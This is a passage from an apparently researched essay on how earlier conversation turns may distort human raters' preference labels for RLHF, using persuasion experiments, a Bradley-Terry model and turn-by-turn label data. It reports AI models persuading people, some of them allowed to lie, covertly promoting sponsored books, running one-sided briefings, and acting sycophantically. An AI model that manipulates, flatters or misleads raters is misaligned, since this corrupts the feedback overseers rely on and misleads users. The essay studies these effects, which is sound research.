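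Information does not have to be correct to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. How strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. The timetable of penalty-free withdrawals in the opening case would count as information here because it gives many specific dates and amounts, even though they all depend on a false rule.

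The conversations also affected what people did. In another experiment in the same series, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. This matters for preference data because a rater's label is also a choice. But the model had instructions to raise money, and the experiment had no group that read a single appeal, so it can't show how much of the 21 pence was due to the conversational format.

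### Answers to the person's own objections

The writer of a static message has to guess what the reader will doubt, while a person in a conversation can raise those doubts directly. If the saver in the opening case had heard something about a tax penalty, she could mention it, and the model could correct itself or explain why she needn't worry. Either answer might convince her more than a general paragraph about retirement accounts.

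The evidence for this explanation is indirect, and some of it points the other way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. Across all methods, this personalisation added only 0.43 points. The personalised message in the American experiments did no better than the general one. Human persuaders gained nothing from attentiveness either. In the 2026 experiments, they reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

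None of this quite rules out the explanation. A person can type their objection in the second turn, so giving it to the model beforehand may be redundant. An answer may also be more persuasive when the person has asked for it.

A better test would keep the facts constant and change only the format. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close. The researchers chose five arguments and five supporting facts about recycling, and another five of each about public transport. Participants received one set as an essay, in a chat with a bot, or in a text-based game. In the chat and the game, participants could not end the session until all five facts had appeared.

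The chatbot did best on participants' own ratings, and it increased how important they thought the topic was. If information alone explained these results, the format should have made no difference. In one sample conversation, the bot says that commuters save over $10,000 a year by using public transport and asks what the participant would do with the money. The participant chooses a new laptop and a new phone. This exchange might help explain the chatbot's advantage, because few people reading the same figure in an essay would stop to think about how they would spend the money.

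However, this result is weak evidence that conversation changes beliefs more than a single message does. A person can come to regard recycling as more important without believing anything new about it. Alavi and colleagues also relied on participants' own reports of how the experience had affected them, which can be misleading. In the same study, people who played the game reported learning less than people who read the essay did, but they scored higher on a quiz a day later.

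### Less arguing back

People may also resist less when they talk with a model. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite of the participant's view. Participants who thought they were talking with an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

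In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said this was because AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or because its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing with AI and were therefore more open to the other side.

Raters know they are talking with a model, so they might hold back from arguing in the same way, but a rater told to look for mistakes may argue more than someone chatting about exercise. The studies also do not compare a conversation with a static message, as premise 1 requires, because both groups had a conversation. Less arguing can explain why people yield more to a supposed AI than to a supposed human, but not why a conversation would persuade more than a static message, since a reader has nobody to argue with. To explain that, people would have to think of fewer objections while chatting than while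 reading.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that this could happen if long messages that arrive instantly give people less opportunity to examine each claim and think of a reply. The slowed model gave people a minute and a half between messages, so its loss of 4.2 points fits this explanation as well as the one about information. But opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, and the models' effects did not fade faster than those of human persuaders. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, 14 per cent of the models' original effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the humans'.

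### One long reply or several short ones

An experimenter could give some people one long reply and others several short replies in a conversation, with the same facts in both. If conversations persuade more because they convey more information, the two groups should change their minds equally. If they persuade more because they answer people's objections, the conversation group should change their minds more, mainly among those who raise objections. A long reply that answered the most common objections in advance would then close part of the gap.

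If people argue back less because long, fast text overwhelms them, a single long reply should be at least as persuasive as a conversation. If they hold back because they think a model's views are fixed, the length of its replies should matter little. Telling them that the model can change its mind should then make the conversation less persuasive but hardly affect the single reply.

The experiments so far suggest that much of a conversation's persuasive advantage comes from the information it contains, with a smaller and less certain part coming from the exchange itself. This makes single-response labelling a weaker remedy, because one reply can contain a lot of information. The unrestricted models in the 2026 experiments made about 37 claims over 6.5 turns, or nearly six per message. An average conversation in the British experiments a year or so earlier contained that many in total. The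 2026 models had instructions to supply facts, but people who ask an assistant about their savings want facts too. A developer who replaced a short conversation with one exhaustive answer might expose raters to just as much persuasion as before.

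## How influence builds up in a conversation, and what it changes in a rater

Premise 2 extends the worry to models that have not been instructed to persuade. It concerns cumulative influence, in which earlier turns change a rater in a way that alters a later judgement without making it more accurate. This would have happened to the saver in the opening case if she rejected the correction in turn three because of the false tax rule from turn one.

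### Changes that do not count

A rater's judgement can also change for the better during a conversation, when she learns something true. If the first answer had explained the 10 per cent tax, the saver would reject a schedule of penalty-free withdrawals that she might have accepted ten minutes earlier.

A rater may also work out what she wants during the conversation. Suppose she asks for the fastest way out of debt, then realises while talking it over that she cares more about retiring at 65. A slower repayment plan now suits her better. She would have chosen differently at the start, but her new choice is more accurate because accuracy, for this kind of advice, means fitting her considered aims. An observer might struggle to tell whether she worked out the new aim herself or the model talked her into it. One check would be to make the case for the old aim to her again and see whether she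 keeps the new one.

Tiredness and distress, unlike cumulative influence, come from the job. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) defines a rater state shift as a systematic, lasting change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-regulation caused by working conditions and other outside pressures. A rater state confound occurs when the label reflects that state rather than a stable view of the replies. For example, someone who has spent the morning labelling violent material might prefer soothing replies in the afternoon, whichever model wrote them.

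The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but reports no measurements of preference raters. To distinguish fatigue from cumulative influence, researchers could have equally tired raters hold conversations of the same length but with different content. Fatigue should affect their labels to a similar degree in each conversation, whereas the effect of cumulative influence would depend on what the model had said.

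Their mathematics also applies to influence by the model. They let the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state s, so that each state has its own difference, d_s. The developer then trains the reward model on the average over all the raters' states. Suppose three quarters of raters don't believe the false tax rule and prefer the correction by a difference of 1, so that 73 in 100 of them choose it. The other quarter believe the rule and have a difference of −1, so 27 in 100 of them choose it. Overall, about 62 in 100 raters choose the correction, and the reward model learns a difference of 0.47, which matches neither group's.

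More labels would not average this out, because a model that tells many savers the same false rule pushes them all the same way.

### Three hard cases

Tutoring is meant to change a rater's judgement. If a model spends four turns teaching a rater the tax rules for early withdrawals, and she then spots an error she would have missed, that change does not count as cumulative influence. But the same conversation may also teach her that good financial advice comes as a numbered checklist, simply because the model writes that way. She would then be better at checking whether an answer gets the tax rules right, but she would underrate answers written in plain paragraphs. The definition therefore has to be applied to each judgement separately, and a developer cannot rule out cumulative influence in a whole conversation by showing that the rater learned something.

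Suppose the saver picks a friendly model's reply because she likes the model, and the reply happens to be correct. If she would have picked it anyway, her liking for the model didn't change the label. If she would otherwise have picked the wrong reply, it made this label more accurate, but only by luck, since she would have trusted the model just as much if it had been wrong. Accuracy has to mean how often she would be right over many such comparisons, including those where the friendly model is wrong, so liking a model helps only to the extent that friendly models are right more often than others.

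*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons that a rater can examine for herself. The researchers treat manipulation as harmful even when the outcome is good. Cumulative influence, by contrast, concerns only the accuracy of the label and requires no intention, so an honest mistake in the first turn is enough to cause it. The study also found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a developer could not learn how much a model had influenced its raters by counting those tactics in transcripts.

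The hardest case is a briefing in which every statement is true. The model could tell the saver how much interest she would avoid and how far her monthly payments would fall, without mentioning the tax. A reply recommending the withdrawal would then look better to her than it should. This is cumulative influence, because the omission makes her later judgement less accurate. But the effect of a partial history depends on what the rater already knew. If the saver had previously read only warnings about early withdrawals, the same briefing might balance what she knew and improve her judgement.

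A study of persuasion can easily miss the effect of one-sidedness when its comparison group also sees one-sided material. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the comparison group read information cards that favoured one option, while the other participants talked for at least five turns with a model that argued for one side. Comparing the two groups measures what a chat adds to one-sided reading, so it does not show any effect that the cards and the chat share.

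### Most movement comes early

Persuasion studies usually measure beliefs only before and after a conversation, so they cannot show when people changed their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's four messages, and at the end. GPT-5 argued against the side the person leaned towards. It was instructed to persuade, allowed to lie, and limited to 300 characters per message.

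In one part of the study, 84 people discussed whether social media are making people stupid. A clustering program sorted them into two groups by how their answers changed. Forty-four people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other 40 moved a long way toward it early on, then drifted part of the way back and settled about 44 points closer than they started.

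The split may be less sharp than it sounds. The researchers set the program to find two groups, so it would have found two even if responses varied smoothly, and they say that the total amount of movement largely determined which group each person was put in. They call their findings provisional and note that asking the same question repeatedly may encourage people to keep their answers steady. Still, if raters respond in a similar way, a conversation would leave many labels unchanged and change others a great deal, as in the calculation above with one misled rater in four.

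*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) followed people through longer conversations. Participants debated one of 50 controversial topics with GPT-4o, which took the opposite side, for at least ten minutes and five messages. A GPT-4.1 classifier then compared each person's successive messages and marked any change of stance. The share of turns with a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn, and changes were rare from turn 21 onwards. Three of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with about 90 per cent of the classifier's labels. But only people who wrote many messages reached the late turns, and they may have been more stubborn than the rest.

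Many of these changes did not last until the end of the debate. People's final opinions differed from their initial ones by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.75 in a group that read an opposing statement and could search the web. That difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's position shifted by 1.19 points, generally towards the person's. A rater judges the model's latest reply, and she may like it because it agrees with her more than earlier ones did, even though her view has not changed.

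Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, found a similar levelling off in Japan, where GPT-4.1 spent five turns encouraging people to eat better. After the conversation, the 120 people who had talked only with the persuader reported accepting its advice more in the second turn than in the first. Their reported acceptance did not rise significantly between turns three and four, or between four and five.

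Decisions may come later than changes of opinion. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to locate the moment of persuasion in 100 conversations from a collection in which one person asks another to give to charity. That moment usually came in the middle or late turns, which may be partly because nobody can agree to donate before being asked.

Early movement suggests that turns don't all add the same amount of influence. "Cumulative" is still a fair word if it means that a change from an early turn remains when the rater judges a later one, but not if it suggests that ten turns have ten times the influence of one. Shortening conversations from ten turns to four might therefore remove little of the influence, and in per-turn comparison the history could affect a rater as early as her second choice. If raters drift back, as some of GPT-5's listeners did, a label given at the end of a conversation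 may even be less affected than one given right after the most persuasive message.

### Models with no instruction to persuade

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an ordinary assistant. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK to rate their view of feminism on a scale from "has not gone far enough" (0) to "has gone too far" (10). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and 16 turns. For one group, the model had no assigned stance. For two others, it was told to maintain one of the two positions if it was tenable, but was not told to persuade anyone. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

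Compared with the control group, GPT-4o with no assigned stance moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". When assigned that position, it moved them 0.96 points, and when assigned the opposite position, it moved them 0.38 points the other way. The researchers infer that GPT-4o already leaned towards the feminist side and argued better for it. The 0.37-point shift would be nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, less than half the shift the same model produced in the British text experiments when instructed to persuade.

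This is the best evidence for premise 2, but it comes from one model and one topic, feminism. That topic carries strong social norms, so some people may have adjusted their answers to what seemed acceptable after discussing it aloud. Participants also exchanged opinions with the model, whereas many raters ask a model for help with a task.

The same experiment suggests that a model can change a person's impression of a conversation without changing their opinion. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled a transcript sycophantic if the model reinforced the person's view, or softened its disagreement so much that the view went unchallenged. It gave this label to 98 per cent of conversations with the no-stance model and 87 per cent in each of the other two groups. Sycophancy was not associated with a change of opinion, but people in sycophantic conversations felt more positive, thought the model agreed with them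 more and found it more persuasive.

The study did not assign sycophancy at random, and fewer than one conversation in ten lacked it, so the estimate of its link with opinions is imprecise. The margin of error is about half a point either way, enough to hide an effect as large as the no-stance model's entire shift. Sycophancy had a much stronger link with people's impressions, which matters for training because a preference label records something closer to an impression than to an opinion on feminism. Those impressions were also a poor guide to influence. People found all three versions of the model about equally persuasive, although one had shifted opinions much more than the others.

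In a shopping experiment, instructions made most of the difference. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, either through a search page or by talking with one of five recent models. The software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so choosing at random would have led to a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

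| Condition | How sponsored books appeared | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | Top of the results, without a label | 22.4% |
| Chat, no instruction to persuade | First in the list, with their original descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, instruction to persuade | Promoted by the model in its own words | 61.2% |
| Chat, instruction to persuade, with disclosure | The same, plus a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
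| Chat, instruction to persuade and to conceal it | Promoted by the model more subtly | 40.7% |

The chat without persuasion instructions listed the sponsored books first, which may explain why people chose them more than 20 per cent of the time. The search page also listed them first, so comparing it with this chat is a fair test of the conversational format. People chose sponsored books 26.8 per cent of the time in the chat and 22.4 per cent on the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade added another 34 points.

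This result is weak evidence against premise 2, because the experiment could not have detected the kind of influence that Frantzi and colleagues found. GPT-4o's answers leaned to one side on feminism, but the shopping models' answers had no existing lean towards the sponsored books, which the software had picked at random. If a model had steered people towards novels that it tends to recommend, sponsored and other books would have gained equally. Together, the experiments suggest that a model without instructions moves people towards whatever its answers already favour, which in the opening case would be the false tax rule. The shift may be small or absent, as in the donation experiment, where advice from a model made no difference to what people gave.

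### Five routes to a rating

The most obvious way earlier turns can affect a rating is by changing the rater's beliefs about the topic, as the false tax rule does in the opening case. But they can also affect a rating without changing those beliefs.

A conversation can also change what the saver counts as a good reply. After two confident answers with exact figures, a reply that the tax depends on her circumstances may seem evasive to her, even if she has no false belief. The evidence for this is indirect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context. A rater's context includes the earlier replies in the conversation.

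The shopping experiment shows how a model might make alternatives look worse. When the models were told to persuade, the behavior that best predicted success was adding caveats to the other books, followed by describing those books flatly. The experiment did not control how much the models did this in each conversation, so the caveats may not have caused the choices. But the pattern resembles the true but one-sided briefing, in which what the rater hears is mostly accurate but often incomplete.

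Liking the model can also influence raters, but experiments disagree about how. In part of Sasaki and Inaba's study, a second AI agent called Yuu joined the conversation as a fellow listener, raised doubts, and then agreed with the persuader in the third turn. Some participants had first chatted with Yuu for five turns about exercise, sleep or cleaning. Their attitudes to food changed by 0.43 points more, on a five-point scale, than those of participants who had not, yet they did not rate the persuader as any more persuasive. The spoken conversations about feminism showed the opposite pattern, in which sycophancy went with higher ratings but no change of opinion. Sasaki and Inaba's participants also got to know Yuu but rated a different agent, whereas a rater who grows fond of a model usually has to judge that same model.

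The history can also affect what she asks next. The saver asks which loan to pay off first because she takes the withdrawal for granted. Jiang and colleagues recorded something similar in a debate on whether online platforms should check users' ages with identity documents. The model suggested that an independent organisation could monitor the checks, and asked which criteria the participant considered essential for choosing one. The participant listed some and moved towards supporting the proposal. Among people who had changed their opinion by the end, 83 per cent of the model's questions about organisations or sources came just before a change of stance, more than for any other tactic. But all such rates look high because they leave out everyone whose opinion had not changed.

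Steering a rater's next question can damage a dataset even when every label is accurate. If the saver never asks whether the withdrawals are really penalty-free, she may never see a reply that would expose the error. This is not strictly cumulative influence, because it affects which replies she judges, not how well she judges them.

In per-turn comparison, she has also chosen the earlier replies herself, so picking the correction would mean accepting that she chose badly. Wu's experiment with swapped choices gives some idea of how such a commitment could form. After each swap, participants were asked why they had chosen a reply they had in fact rejected. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected reply instead, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

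Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choice between two faces carried over into their later choices, and swapping their answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. Believing that they chose something may therefore be enough to commit people to it. But Wu did not ask participants to make a further choice between replies, and people who cannot recall which reply they picked may feel little need to defend it.

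Raters may be unable to report this influence. In a classic experiment that Wu describes, people chose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned its position. In the shopping experiment, only 22 per cent of people noticed any bias when the model was instructed to persuade them but was not instructed to hide it. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and they kept it about as often in every condition, so a rater might stand by an influenced label as firmly as any other. Even written explanations like those in Community Alignment would probably not reveal a liking for the model.

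### How raters differ from participants in persuasion studies

Researchers usually assign the topic in a persuasion study, whereas raters often choose their own. Someone who asks about her own finances may know more about them than about an arbitrary policy, but people also tend to ask about what they don't know. Moore and colleagues had 106 people discuss a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 still swayed them significantly more than a conversation on an unrelated subject swayed a control group. But the control group had only nine people, and GPT-5 was trying to persuade.

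Raters also have a reason to be critical, because judging is their task. A disclosure warning had little effect on the shoppers. The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, which may be due to chance. But the shoppers were looking for something to read, and a person looking for errors might make better use of a warning. Even so, a rater can only catch errors that she knows enough to recognise or has time to check.

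Participants in these experiments had one conversation each, so the results cannot show whether influence carries over from one conversation to the next. Some raters have hundreds of conversations, and that practice might make them more sceptical or get them used to how one model tends to respond.

Perhaps the largest difference is that most persuasion studies ask about policies or values on which people already have views, while raters often have no opinion on the question. The saver has a lot of money at stake but no opinion about the age at which withdrawals become penalty-free. Jiang and colleagues, summarising decades of research, note that weakly held attitudes shift with relatively little effort, while beliefs tied to a person's identity are harder to change. In this respect, persuasion studies may underestimate how easily a model can influence a rater.

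Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of weakly held judgements in two datasets of the kind used for RLHF. Raters' inconsistencies leaned in a particular direction, so they would not simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers argue that some of the raters' answers do not express a preference.

If a rater has no view until she sees the replies, the conversation has no earlier opinion to change, but it can still affect the one she forms. A study that measured her opinion before and after would have no meaningful baseline. Researchers would instead have to show the same two replies to raters with different conversation histories and see whether their choices differ.

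## Does comparing two replies cancel the influence of the conversation?

A conversation may leave the saver in the opening case trusting or liking the model more. If she then chooses between two replies from that model, the extra goodwill should help both equally, so her choice should stay the same. This is the best objection to premise 3, which holds that raters choose differently because of the history. The objection holds when the history raises or lowers both options equally (a shared shift), but not when it favours one option over the other (a differential shift).

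### A model of one comparison

Some simple algebra separates the two effects. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Write h for the history and y for a reply. The value that the rater sees in the reply is

V(y) = q(y) + c(h) + k(h) g(y)

Here q is the value an informed rater would give the reply, and c is the shared shift, such as goodwill towards the model. The term g runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reply fits what the history has made her believe, while k is the strength of that belief. For replies A and B after the same history, the difference is

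V(A) − V(B) = q(A) − q(B) + k(h) [g(A) − g(B)]

The shared shift c has dropped out, however large it was. The belief k remains unless both replies fit it equally well.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training models on preference labels without a separate reward model, proves a general version of the cancellation. If two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, they predict the same choices and lead to the same trained model. In a multi-turn label the history is part of the prompt, so goodwill that helps both replies equally changes neither the predicted choices nor the trained model. However, the proof treats the prompt as given, while in a conversation the model has written part of it.

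In the opening case, the schedule of penalty-free withdrawals repeats the error, so we give it a q of 0 and a g of 1. We give the correction a q of 0.8 and a g of 0. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference into the chance that the saver picks the schedule.

| Strength of the false belief (k) | Value of schedule minus value of correction | Chance of picking the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.3 | 21% |
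| 0 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 67% |

If the rater takes no belief from the history, she still picks the wrong reply 31 per cent of the time, because the formula allows for oversights and differences in taste. She is equally likely to pick either reply when the belief is as strong as the gap in quality. A negative k describes a rater who has caught the model in a false claim and now distrusts any reply that repeats it, so the history improves her label.

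The gap in quality between the replies matters as much as the strength of the belief. If the correction were better by 3 instead of 0.8, a belief of 1.5 would raise the chance of a wrong choice only from 5 to 18 per cent. Influence is therefore most likely to reverse a choice when the replies are close in quality. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both replies scored highly, partly because two good replies tend to have similar scores. As assistants improve, raters will face more close pairs, where a weaker belief is enough to reverse the choice, but better assistants should also give raters fewer false beliefs.

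Even a rater's goodwill from earlier turns may not cancel when she compares two replies. In Anthropic's procedure, the two replies could come from different models, and a rater who has enjoyed three warm, chatty answers may prefer whichever new reply sounds more like them. In the formula, g would then measure how well a reply fits a familiar manner instead of a false belief, and the arithmetic would be the same.

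### When the options have different histories

In parallel conversations, each model builds up its own goodwill, so the difference in value includes c(h_A) − c(h_B). Suppose two models give equally good advice and plant no false beliefs, but one has built up 0.5 more goodwill. That model wins 62 per cent of the votes, a lead of about 87 Elo points by the conversion that Bai and colleagues used.

On Arena, about 12 per cent of votes were first votes after several turns with the same two models. If goodwill affected only those votes, the lead would shrink to about 10 Elo points, which could still reverse the order of the top two models.

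Tone is one possible source of such a gap. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes recent models as more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and introduces a version of the ranking that adjusts for emojis and for sentiment, from very negative to very positive. After four turns with a cheerful model and a dry one, a visitor may like the cheerful one more. The adjustment could remove some of that advantage, but not any advantage a model gained in other ways, such as by agreeing with the visitor.

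When raters give a whole conversation a single score, nothing cancels out, because the score reflects the quality of the advice, any goodwill and false beliefs the conversation created, and the rater's mood and standards. Smith and colleagues found that scores for one model at a time depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because the pool of crowdworkers changed. They therefore tested all four chatbots at the same time. This evens out the differences between days but doesn't remove the goodwill a chatbot earned during its conversation.

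Chen and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of comparison. Their "prefix preferences" compare replies to the same unfinished conversation, so if that conversation shifts the ratings of both replies equally, the shift cancels. In their "chain-based preferences", raters compare complete conversations that share only the opening question, so the goodwill a rater develops during each conversation still affects the label.

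Comparing two replies also cancels the merits and faults of earlier turns, along with the goodwill. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, argue that this is a general weakness of preference data. Widely used datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and of conversations that differ only in the last turn, so reward models learn little about whether an assistant stays consistent.

Li and colleagues generated two versions of each conversation by having Gemini 1.5 Pro play both user and assistant. In one version, the assistant had a hidden instruction to reply worse at every turn. They added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model on the mixture. They then used the reward model to pick the best of several candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those produced using a reward model trained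 without the extra pairs.

No person judged either set of conversations, so the experiment did not test influence on raters. Its results suggest that comparing whole conversations yields information that last-turn comparisons lack. A developer who uses human raters to get that information has to accept that their goodwill will not cancel out of the labels.

### How one choice affects the next

Comparing two replies at each turn protects a single choice from any influence that shifts a rater's opinion of both replies equally, but her choices across turns are not independent. The reply she picks becomes part of the conversation history for her next choice, and it can also change which replies she sees.

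Suppose the saver makes four choices, about the usual number in Anthropic's conversations, each between a reply that repeats the tax error and one that avoids it. The values are the same as in the opening case, with k at 1.5 if she has just picked an erroneous reply and 0 otherwise. Her chance of picking the error is 31 per cent at the first choice. It rises to 42 per cent at the second, because she may now hold the false belief, and then to 46 and 48 per cent at the third and fourth. The rise slows because she drops the belief whenever she picks a correct reply.

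In this example, one early mistake makes further mistakes more likely, so four labels from one conversation contain less independent evidence than labels from four different people. Lambert notes that splitting a long conversation into separate training examples will bias the data unless it is done carefully.

The calculation also assumes that the model keeps offering one right and one wrong reply, which may be optimistic. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated users who revealed a task's details gradually. The models guessed at missing details and gave wrong answers. Later attempts could build on earlier ones, and the final solutions were longer than when the models received the whole task at once.

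In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) call the spread of errors and habits from one reply to the next "context pollution". In one of their examples, a user asks for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and three turns later asks for t-SNE instead. With its earlier answer still in the conversation, the model copied a UMAP setting into the new code and introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier answer, the model wrote correct code.

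If the saver picks the false answer in turn one, both options in turn two may therefore be based on it. Then g is 1 for both, and even the effect of her false belief cancels. Her label may be sound, but it gives a reward model no information about the 10 per cent tax.

Huang and colleagues estimated that 36.4 per cent of user messages in real multi-turn conversations could be answered from the message alone. For these messages, the model should be less likely to repeat its earlier mistakes, and a rater has less need to draw on her earlier beliefs when judging the answer.

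In Anthropic's early data, workers' choices of which reply to continue from changed the dataset. Workers asking for help picked the better reply, so their conversations tended to improve, while workers trying to provoke harmful answers picked the more harmful reply, so theirs got worse. Bai and colleagues believe this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have raters steer towards better replies. These workers were following instructions rather than being influenced by the model, but a choice that the model had influenced would affect the rest of the conversation in the same way.

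### Labels turn by turn

If a conversation distorts raters' choices more as it goes on, labels from later turns might differ from those from early turns. Few researchers have published labels broken down by turn, and most of those who have did so for other reasons.

Bai and colleagues checked how often their reward models gave the higher score to the reply that the worker had chosen. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first turn and nearly constant after that. The conversation could still have distorted the workers' choices, because a consistent bias is as predictable as good judgement.

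A reward model's accuracy can stay almost the same even when a false belief leads most raters to choose the wrong reply. In the opening case, 69 per cent of savers with no false belief choose the correction, so a reward model that always scores the correction higher matches their choices 69 per cent of the time. With a false belief of 1.5, 67 per cent choose the schedule, so a reward model that always scores the schedule higher matches their choices 67 per cent of the time. The reward model's input also includes the earlier turns, so it can learn which histories go with which choices.

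Bai and colleagues also found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched how often workers chose each reply. That doesn't rule out influence either, because a model that correctly predicts a 67 per cent vote for the schedule is calibrated whether or not the conversation influenced the vote.

Longer conversations are harder to judge, so the small drop after the first turn isn't evidence of influence either. The annotators who checked items for *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark on the safety of AI tutors, agreed less about multi-turn conversations than about single exchanges. The difference averaged 0.05 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The benchmark's developers think people found it hard to tell when in a conversation a problem arose.

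Win rates are more informative than accuracy because they show which way the choices went. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model of that name, compared the model with ChatGPT and found no trend in Llama 2's win rate as the number of turns increased. But when Meta removed ChatGPT's standing instructions, Llama 2 won nearly 49 per cent of comparisons on single-turn prompts and 44 per cent overall, so it must have done worse on longer ones. This may only mean that ChatGPT was better at long conversations. Even a flat win rate would not exclude influence, since raters' false beliefs could make many individual labels wrong while helping each model about equally often.

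Smith and colleagues also reported their crowdworkers' choices turn by turn. The table shows how often workers preferred BlenderBot's reply over each variant's. The last row gives the share of its replies that workers marked favourably when they talked only with BlenderBot.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the variant with no minimum reply length | 40% | 56% | 67% | 67% | 74% | 72% |
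| Against the smaller variant | 26% | 56% | 51% | 54% | 38% | 62% |
| Against the variant without dialogue training | 70% | 78% | 74% | 89% | 81% | 89% |
| BlenderBot alone, favourable marks | 67% | 71% | 72% | 70% | 72% | 70% |

Workers marked each model alone, so there was no comparison to cancel any goodwill that built up over the conversation. Such goodwill should have raised the share of favourable marks, but it stayed at about 70 per cent. For the variant without dialogue training, the share fell from 67 to 46 per cent as its replies made less and less sense in context. Each figure is based on about 60 marks, which gives a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed.

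A shared shift cannot explain why the win rates rose. BlenderBot's win rate against the variant with no minimum reply length rose from 56 per cent in the second turn to 72 per cent in the sixth. Workers who had already picked several long replies may have come to expect them, which would be a differential shift, or BlenderBot's replies may have become better suited to the conversation. Most of the win rates are based on only a few dozen choices, so chance could account for much of the change after the second turn.

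In those experiments, each worker's earlier choices shaped the later options. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) avoided this by using a fixed script. At each turn of a negotiation training exercise, 38 participants chose between a line by a human writer and one by a version of Llama 3, and the dialogue then followed the script whichever they chose. The share who chose Llama's line ranged from 5 per cent in turn 12 to 68 per cent in turn 19, with no significant trend over the 23 turns.

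Afterwards, participants rated the same lines one by one. The gap in overall quality moved in the human writer's favour by about 0.03 points per turn on a five-point scale, or about 0.6 points over the whole dialogue. A shift shared by both sets of ratings would not have changed the gap, so the simplest explanation is that Llama's lines got worse. The lines also differed from turn to turn by far more than any plausible effect of the history. To avoid tiring people, Lu and colleagues gave each participant only half of the turns, so comparing early with late turns partly means comparing different people.

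The largest breakdown comes from Compar:IA, a French government arena where visitors hold parallel conversations and then vote. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026) analysed 137,113 votes, 11.3 per cent of which came after more than one turn. They tested which features of the text were associated with winning, controlling for which models wrote it. They included everything the visitor had seen before voting.

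Bold type mattered much less in longer conversations. If two models were otherwise evenly matched, the one that used one standard deviation more bold type won about 57 per cent of votes after a single turn and 52 per cent after several. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for length and language, the figures were 54 and 51 per cent. The advantage of a more varied vocabulary hardly changed with the number of turns.

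Part of this drop might be an artefact, since bold type accumulates over several turns and visitors may respond to the amount in each reply rather than the total. But lists and length accumulate too, and their links with winning fell less.

The result seems to contradict the idea that a conversation makes people judge more superficially, but visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may have harder questions or read more carefully from the start. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore treat the difference as descriptive rather than causal. The analysis also covers only presentation. It would not show whether a visitor who pays less attention to bold type after three turns also pays more attention to whether an answer fits a false tax rule.

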